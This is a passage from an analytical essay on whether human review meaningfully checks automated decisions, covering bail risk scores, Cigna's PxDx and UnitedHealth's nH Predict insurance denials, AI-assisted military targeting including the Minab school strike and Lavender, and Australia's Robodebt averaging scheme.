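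Griffin and colleagues' two tentative explanations are that the score was poor at distinguishing risky people from others in Dane County and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a commissioner with complete control over bail decisions could have almost no effect on the crime rate. Before these findings were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that from January 2020 the score would be available for every eligible defendant in custody.

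In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### When a person and software do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People using AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

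Within this average, the combination tended to beat both people and software where people were better alone, but adding a person tended to make the result worse where the software was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 69%. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for choosing which of the software's answers to reject. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 90%. A person who knows birds can use the software's help on difficult photographs and ignore it on the rest.

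Dane County did not benefit from the score, although by this pattern it should have, since the judge seems to have been at least as good as the score. This was probably because the score gave the judge so little information. A person who is better than the software benefits from it only if it is right about some of the cases that the person gets wrong. In Allegheny County, the reversed accuracy figures make it impossible to say which side of the split applies.

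Most of the experiments also used tasks with known answers. All of them predate current models, so the software may now outperform people on more tasks.

### For and against overrides

Supporters of overrides can point to Allegheny County, where people who could hear the call and open the records repeatedly noticed danger in cases with faulty low scores. Better statistics would not have corrected those scores, because the tool lacked the relevant facts. In Dane County, the judge's leniency spared people unnecessary bail that they would have faced if the judge had followed the score.

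Opponents of overrides also have good evidence. Before Allegheny County had the tool, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones, and their decisions varied from one screener to another. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky courts in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges individually and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked and reacted less to striking details.

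I think these settings differ mainly in what the person has to know. A screener partly has to judge the present, such as whether a toddler is alone tonight, and a caller may have just told her something that isn't in the records yet. A bail judge has to predict what a stranger will do over the coming months, and a good impression at a short hearing is weak evidence of that. The kind of error also matters, because a person with access to the files can see that a score doesn't account for an earlier removal. But when the data are correct and the formula predicts that three people in ten will reoffend, nobody can tell by looking which three.

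An override deserves more trust when it rests on a specific fact that the score did not include. An office could ask for that fact whenever someone overrides, although Sterz and colleagues warn that paperwork discourages overrides. It would also have to tell staff what the score includes, which Allegheny's screeners did not know. With these records, the office could check the facts later and compare reviewers by how many errors they correct and how many they introduce. If Angelova and colleagues' finding holds elsewhere, the office's average would hide a few people whose overrides improve on the score.

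## Health insurance denials: a doctor's signature without a doctor's review

Allegheny County's call screeners could correct a faulty score because they heard the call and could open the family's records. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, also had the formal power to reject their software's recommendations, but former employees say the doctors signed denials without opening the patient's file. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes the process using internal documents and interviews.

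### How PxDx worked

American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. In many states, a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, must review such a claim before the company rejects it. A nurse usually screens the claim first. Former executives said each denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them.

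PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", made those denials cheap:

1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
4. If they did not, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signed denials in batches, and each patient received a letter with the doctor's name on it.

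One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. According to the internal documents, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but if a proper review takes five minutes, 100 hours is enough for only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, with no time left for the rest. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

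Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the process to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that no one lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. In the lawsuit that followed, Cigna said in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also said that the figure of 1.2 seconds was inaccurate, but didn't offer another.

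PxDx may well have sped up many payments, though it is unclear what share of the claims it approved. But a 2014 decision to add a nerve test to the list shows that Cigna also expected it to save money through denials. The company had been paying for the test without review. It estimated that listing the test would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost even $200, processing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan would save money only if the doctor's part cost less than $135 per denial.

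Even by Cigna's account, the doctor mostly repeated a comparison the software had already made. Someone who sees only the two codes and the policy can catch a software fault, but cannot learn that the patient had a good reason for the test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second company doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer read his records and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

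Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argued that it only identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each by hand would add to the cost of medicine. This is a reasonable defence of automatic checks for excluded services or wrong codes. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, automatically rejects claims for wrong codes but not on medical grounds. Cigna sent van Terheyden a medical judgement signed by a doctor, when it could have told him that his diagnosis was not on its list and asked for his records.

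### An estimate of when a patient should go home

The dispute over UnitedHealth's software concerns patients who are still in care, so a denial can end their treatment or leave them to pay for the rest of it. They have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Some need a stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital, and naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020, periodically checks whether they still qualify. Its program, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how far they will recover and what help they will need at home.

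UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the company divides the work. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who alone can deny coverage. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review, but they make the final choice. The company says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict's estimate.

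The plaintiffs allege that the software replaced the physicians' judgement. Part of the case against the company concerns pressure on staff. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days projected. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average across patients, a coordinator could let one stay run long but would have to offset it with shorter stays elsewhere. Either way, staff with a goal that tight would have to treat the forecast as an instruction. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for planning care and that the company doesn't use it to decide coverage.

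Both sides could be partly right. A physician could judge every referred case independently even if the software's estimate influenced how often cases were reviewed and which ones reached her. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, the chance of a wrongful ending during a stay is about 10% with two reviews (1 − 0.95²) and about 19% with four (1 − 0.95⁴), even if the physicians are equally careful. To measure the software's influence, a court would therefore need the review dates, referrals and staff targets as well as the physicians' notes.

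The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about nH Predict itself, because naviHealth took over much of the review process at the same time and the pandemic disrupted care in the same years. In addition, the Senate's figures concern requests for approval before a stay, and UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on nH Predict to deny those.

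### Where the lawsuits stand

Both cases are proposed class actions, in which a few patients ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The courts have so far ruled only on which claims can continue, not on what the doctors did.

In the Cigna case, Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 that some patients could pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd, who had to assume at that stage that the patients' account was true, refused to read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported. He dismissed their direct claim for benefits. Some other claims failed because Cigna produced evidence that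 it had not used the software on them, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. Those patients evidently could not tell how Cigna had reached its decision.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked to move the patients' request for class status to October 29 and the last written arguments on it to March 2027. Trial was set for November 30, 2027. A similar case against Cigna is pending in Connecticut. The company argues that the patients cannot sue as a class because the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim. The patients answer that they all went through one process in which no doctor considered those differences.

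In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written statement to members that clinical staff and physicians make its decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on the program's purpose, the work of its internal AI Review Board, and how it evaluated and paid the staff concerned. The company did not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. Putting the documents ahead of the code seems right, because the code would not show whether staff had a target to meet.

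UnitedHealth still denies the allegations. In September 2026 the court let it add a defence based on a doctrine that restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members paid too much for plans that promised a human review they did not get. An earlier order by the magistrate judge, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class status and set a December 2027 deadline for the case to be ready for trial. In her September *Scheduling Order* (2026), Elkins asked the parties to propose new dates, so both deadlines may slip.

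Both cases depend heavily on what the insurers promised. If a company had never told its members that doctors would make the decisions, it might have avoided some of these legal claims, whatever its doctors did.

### Who can answer for a denial

The employee at the wheel of the Uber test car bore the liability for its fatal crash, which makes the case an example of a moral crumple zone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed that idea in a 2019 paper, comparing a person who is blamed despite having little control to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew had to take over in a situation they had little practice handling because of automation. Much of the public discussion then focused on the pilots' errors.

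Blame can fall on the wrong person even when records identify everyone involved. In the philosophy preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) distinguishes between whether a decision can be traced to someone and whether that person exercised the judgement they are held responsible for. In Walton's example, a recruiter approves a shortlist ranked by software. The firm can name her, and she could have changed the list, but she never considered the definition of a good employee that the ranking depended on. Walton recommends that designers ask who chose the system's goals and standards, who verified the output, who accepted it and who takes responsibility for the final result.

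A PxDx denial is easy to trace to a doctor because her name is on the letter. She can explain that the codes did not match, but not why this patient did not need this test, because she did not consider it. She is only partly in a moral crumple zone. Unlike the Air France pilots, she had no emergency to deal with and could have refused to sign a medical judgement she had not made, so it is fair to hold her answerable for signing. But she did not write the list, and Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. The lawsuits name the companies as defendants, so legal blame has not fallen only on the doctors.

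If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, its medical director is in a better position, because she has read the record and applied Medicare's criteria and can give the patient her own reasons. She still cannot answer for any target that determined when the case reached her. If there was such a target, the care coordinator fits Elish's description more closely. Coordinators deal directly with patients and families but cannot issue a denial, and managers could hold them to an estimate they did not produce.

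Cigna is answerable for the rules. Its managers considered the nerve test, predicted the savings and the "negative customer experience", and put it on the list. In Walton's terms, they set the goal and the standard, and the company's own presentation records this. But they judged a category of claims, and no one judged van Terheyden's claim until he appealed. Better record-keeping would not have identified a doctor who had considered his case before then, because none had. Having someone answer for the rule may be enough for a plain exclusion, such as cosmetic surgery. But a finding of medical necessity is about a particular patient, so someone has to have looked at that patient's circumstances.

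### What American law requires

California already allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care on medical grounds, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires that person to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who approved a denial after only comparing two codes would probably not meet this standard. Under the same law, software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

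Arizona, Texas and Maryland also passed laws in 2025. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgement. Texas's SB 815 prohibits automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", and Maryland's HB 820 bars software from denying care. Laws that regulate software can lead to disputes over which software they cover. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Arizona's final text avoids this problem because it regulates the doctor's review, regardless of what prompted the denial.

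State laws leave large gaps. Most Americans with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage has its own federal rules, which since 2024 have required insurers to base medical decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must also review a denial. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has explained that an insurer may use a predicted length of stay to assist a decision but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. This guidance covers the grounds for a denial but not a computer program's influence on when the insurer reviews a patient.

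CMS is also testing software in traditional Medicare, where advance approval was rare. Its WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. The clinician therefore works for a company that earns more when it refuses more, which makes it harder to ensure what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

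| Rule | Who must decide a denial | Records and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician who has considered the individual patient | Regulators may inspect the software |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director, case by case | Nothing specific to software |
| Texas SB 815 | Not an automated system, even in part | Regulators may audit its use at any time |
| Maryland HB 820 | Not software | Insurers report whether they used software in denials |
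| Medicare Advantage rules | A physician or other suitable professional | Insurers publish figures on denials and appeals |
| WISeR | A licensed clinician | CMS can audit the companies |

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. The existing time limits instead require insurers to decide quickly. Medicare Advantage insurers, for example, have had to answer ordinary requests for advance approval within seven days since January 2026, and urgent ones within 72 hours. Patients benefit from quick answers, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet the deadline by shortening each review.

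A doctor could easily get around a legal minimum review time of, say, three minutes by leaving the file open and doing something else. A log of which records the doctor opened, combined with a second review of a random sample of denials, would be harder to fake. People outside Cigna learned about the 1.2 seconds only because the company tracked its doctors' output for its own purposes.

### What appeals can show

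Insurers often reverse denials on appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

The reversal rate of about 82% applies only to denials that were appealed. At these appeal and reversal rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. Nobody reconsidered the other 883, so the share of all denials that were mistaken could be anywhere from about 10%, if those 883 were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a decision that was reasonable given the documents it first had. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though some of the sickest patients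 may be the least able to.

The problem is worse where appeals are rarer. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which is understandable when the bill is a few hundred dollars. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On those figures, which the company disputes, the 90% success rate is based on about two denials in every thousand. In the federally run insurance marketplaces, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and KFF found that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. The difference from Medicare Advantage could reflect who appeals and what they appeal as much as how well the insurers decide.

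An outside review of sampled denials avoids most of this selection bias because it includes patients who never appealed. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Physicians and coding experts examined a sample and found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample was small, and the review did not separate denials that involved software from the rest.

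## Military targeting: human approval at high speed

An air strike can't be reversed on appeal like a wrongful insurance denial, so human checks on targeting have to work before anyone fires. They also have to work fast. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of going to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and 13,000 within a month, according to the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir. On the first day, missiles also hit a primary school in Minab.

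### From sensor to strike

Before a strike, military staff have to settle a series of questions. Maven reportedly helps with most of them.

| Step | Question | Maven's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Is something there? | Brings satellite images, radar and other data together |
| Identifying | What is it, and is it a military objective? | Analyses images and summarises documents |
| Nominating | Should it become a target, and how urgent is it? | Suggests targets and helps rank them |
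| Checking protected sites | Is it a school, a hospital or another site that forces must not strike? | Unclear |
| Estimating civilian harm | How many civilians might the strike kill? | Suggests weapons, which affect the estimate |
| Legal review | Would the strike be lawful? | None reported |
| Approval | Does a commander with the authority order it? | Can connect an approved target to a weapon |

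*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how people check a fixed site chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise a target list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. A commander then approves the strike.

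Human approval can be a very short step. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that an operator may only need to approve a target before Palantir's software links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave this approval through a phone or tablet.

Accounts differ on what the language models inside Maven do. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Anthropic's Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The first account probably overstates Claude's role, since many fixed sites were on lists that long predated the model.

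### What is known about Minab

Some facts do not depend on unnamed officials. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified by name at least 157 people killed at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy, 123 of them children. The school was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images reviewed for NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) show that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Video shows an American-made Tomahawk missile hitting the base the same day, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

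Airwars found that, as of June, the United States had said only that the Minab attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26. A United Nations mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The explanation of how the school became a target comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. An analyst reportedly noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for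 "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators in the unpublished inquiry had blamed old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people, not AI. Both could be right about the events, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had left wrongly labelled in the database. The evidence about Maven's part is much weaker than the evidence for the outdated record, which several news organisations have reported and which fits the satellite images.

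Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. Dataconomy quotes Louis Mosley, head of Palantir's British business, as telling the BBC that responsibility for how militaries use Maven was "not our role". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and did not know what part Claude had played. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reports Amodei's view that the use of Claude did not breach Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

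Both companies therefore point to the military, which has not publicly said who approved the strike or on what evidence. The military may also lack the records to establish what part the software played. Asked about another deadly strike, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). A junior officer who approved a target from a bad file could end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame despite having far less control than a commander who knowingly bypassed a warning.

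### Why the last approval cannot repair the first record

Suppose a database lists a school as a naval barracks. A check against the list of protected sites finds nothing, because that list has no school at that address. The estimate of civilian harm is based on the assumption that the people inside are sailors. A lawyer considers whether forces may attack a naval barracks and correctly concludes that they may. Each person may have worked carefully, but the commander receives a file in which everything agrees because they all relied on the same mistake.

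A set of checks catches many more errors when the checks are independent. If five checks each caught half of all errors (an assumed figure) and their failures were unrelated, only about 3% of errors would get through (0.5⁵). But if all five take the building's label from the same record, a wrong label can pass all of them, and a sixth check using that record would not help. Someone has to consult a different source, which would not have been difficult in this case. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

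A commander could not have told from the file that the building listed as a barracks was a school, but could have seen that the record was old. If Cohen's sources are right, the people approving strikes had that warning and could have sent the targets back for checking. Software could enforce such checks by blocking any target whose latest image is more than, say, 30 days old until a reviewer has examined a new one. This would delay some legitimate strikes, and commanders could still demand exceptions, but the system would record who asked for them.

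Checks after a strike can also stop the same fault from causing another mistaken strike. Analysts normally carry out a third, more thorough stage of damage assessment, using all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. A US official disputed part of this, telling CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

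### Minutes per target

The time available for each review depends on the number of targets and reviewers:

minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (targets × reviews per target)

The military has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran. The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer spends a full 12-hour shift on reviews. The daily figure of 414 is the other 12,000 reported targets divided by the remaining 29 days of the first month.

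| Targets per day | Reviewers (assumed) | Reviews per target (assumed) | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (reported minimum) | 20 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 (reported minimum) | 20 | 2 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 (reported minimum) | 100 | 2 | 36.0 |
| 414 (average from reported totals) | 20 | 2 | 17.4 |

On these assumptions, the military would need 167 reviewers to give each of 1,000 targets two one-hour reviews in a day. It did not have to review them all that day, because staff had prepared many of them in advance. If reviewers had 48 hours, the times in the first three rows would double. But staff also prepared targets under pressure. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that staff added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack.

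More review time helps only if reviewers can use it to find something new. They might notice a playground in a recent photograph within seven minutes, but even an hour might not be enough to discover that a site had changed if the image was seven years old, as the one used for Minab reportedly was.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about review times comes from Israel's war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

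According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the program was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Checking for a man's voice would catch some mistakes, such as a phone that had passed to a woman, but could not distinguish a militant from a male civilian. A reviewer who checked only the voice would be doing little more than the insurance doctors who signed denials in batches.

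The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The rules alone cannot settle the dispute, because the officers' claims are about what happened in practice. Logs of what analysts opened, and for how long, could help much more to settle it, but neither side has published any.

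The reported problem with Lavender also differs from the one at Minab. A recent overhead image shows how a building is used, but usually not whether a person belongs to an armed group. A reviewer may therefore need hours of intelligence work to form an independent view of someone the software has marked.

### Speed, consistency and the critics

Commanders want speed because a target such as a missile launcher may move or fire before a slow review ends. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Albergotti reports that Maven can condense hours or days of planning into minutes. Its supporters argue that distinguishing better between targets reduces harm to civilians.

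Software can apply the same check to every file, however tired the staff are. People working without AI have made terrible mistakes too. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. At Minab, a program that compared old and new images of every site might have found the playground and the new walls that human reviewers missed.

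Critics doubt that militaries are using the software this way. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether targets are legitimate, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still under way in November. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London quoted by MyJoyOnline, fears that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software will come to depend on it.

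The software can also misidentify objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Those figures are old, and current software may do much better. But even at an assumed error rate of 0.5% in target records, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include 65 mistaken ones.

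Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. His criticism seems the most useful because it suggests a better use for the same technology. Nominating targets faster adds to reviewers' workload, but the software could instead look for evidence against each target, which could help them reject targets.

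### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have said the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and need not mean manual control of every action. The directive sets no minimum review time and no limit on the number of targets per reviewer.

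It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a program that only recommends targets to a person, even if that person nearly always accepts the recommendations. Its coverage is less clear for the arrangement Rozouvan describes, in which the software also connects the sensor to the weapon. That combination could count as a semi-autonomous weapon, but the operator's tap on a tablet might then count as selecting the target.

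The law of war applies whatever software a commander uses. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to say that commanders must presume a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. How this rule applies to Minab depends largely on whether the analyst's note counts as available information, since the note reportedly existed but was not in the target database.

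The 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support systems. It calls for training the people who use or approve them to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding.

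## Robodebt: when the written rule is wrong

The school at Minab reportedly became a target because a record was out of date. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the rule itself was wrong and would have produced false debts even from perfect records. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used this rule to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients.

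### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the law ties each payment to income in that fortnight, but the tax office holds yearly totals. Staff used to investigate mismatches between reported earnings and tax office totals by hand. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they seldom spread a yearly total evenly over the fortnights. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed and other evidence suggested the result was reliable.

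Robodebt made averaging the default. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process:

1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
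5. If they failed to prove it, the department demanded part of the benefit back.

This simplified example uses invented benefit rates. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work for 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit.

| Per fortnight | While working | While out of work |
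|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | Not relevant, as she received none | A$50 |

The last figure comes from the benefit formula, and the debt follows from it:

- benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50
- false debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

She reported her income honestly, and the yearly total of A$26,000 is correct. The calculation is wrong only about when she earned it. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming the full benefit would have the same yearly total but would owe the money.

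The department pursued debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job six years earlier. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Under the fifth step, not responding had the same effect as admitting the debt.

When critics questioned the scheme's accuracy, the department replied that about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. This didn't show that the debts were accurate, because averaging could itself have produced them. The department already had a warning from a better test before the scheme began. Its own 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, though that figure does not show how large the differences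 were.

Evidence in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a 2021 Federal Court of Australia case, showed that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

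### Putting staff back into the process

Automation was only part of the problem. Staff began applying the new approach by hand in July 2015, a year before the online system went live, and this alone greatly increased the use of averaging. In 2017, after months of public criticism, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt from an average. But over the next three financial years, the department still used averages in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

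Staff at that step could check whether someone had sent in payslips, but if there were none, the approved method was still to use the average. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, staff had little causal power over the most important fault. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns with her supervisor, a help desk and two directors, and in January 2017 with the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

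Appeals did not fix the rule either, though they could cancel individual debts. In March 2017 a tribunal decided that averaged income was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal the decision, but it went on averaging other people's incomes and produced thousands more debts.

### The legal advice and the people responsible

The Department of Social Services, a separate department that was responsible for welfare law, had obtained advice in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials at Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

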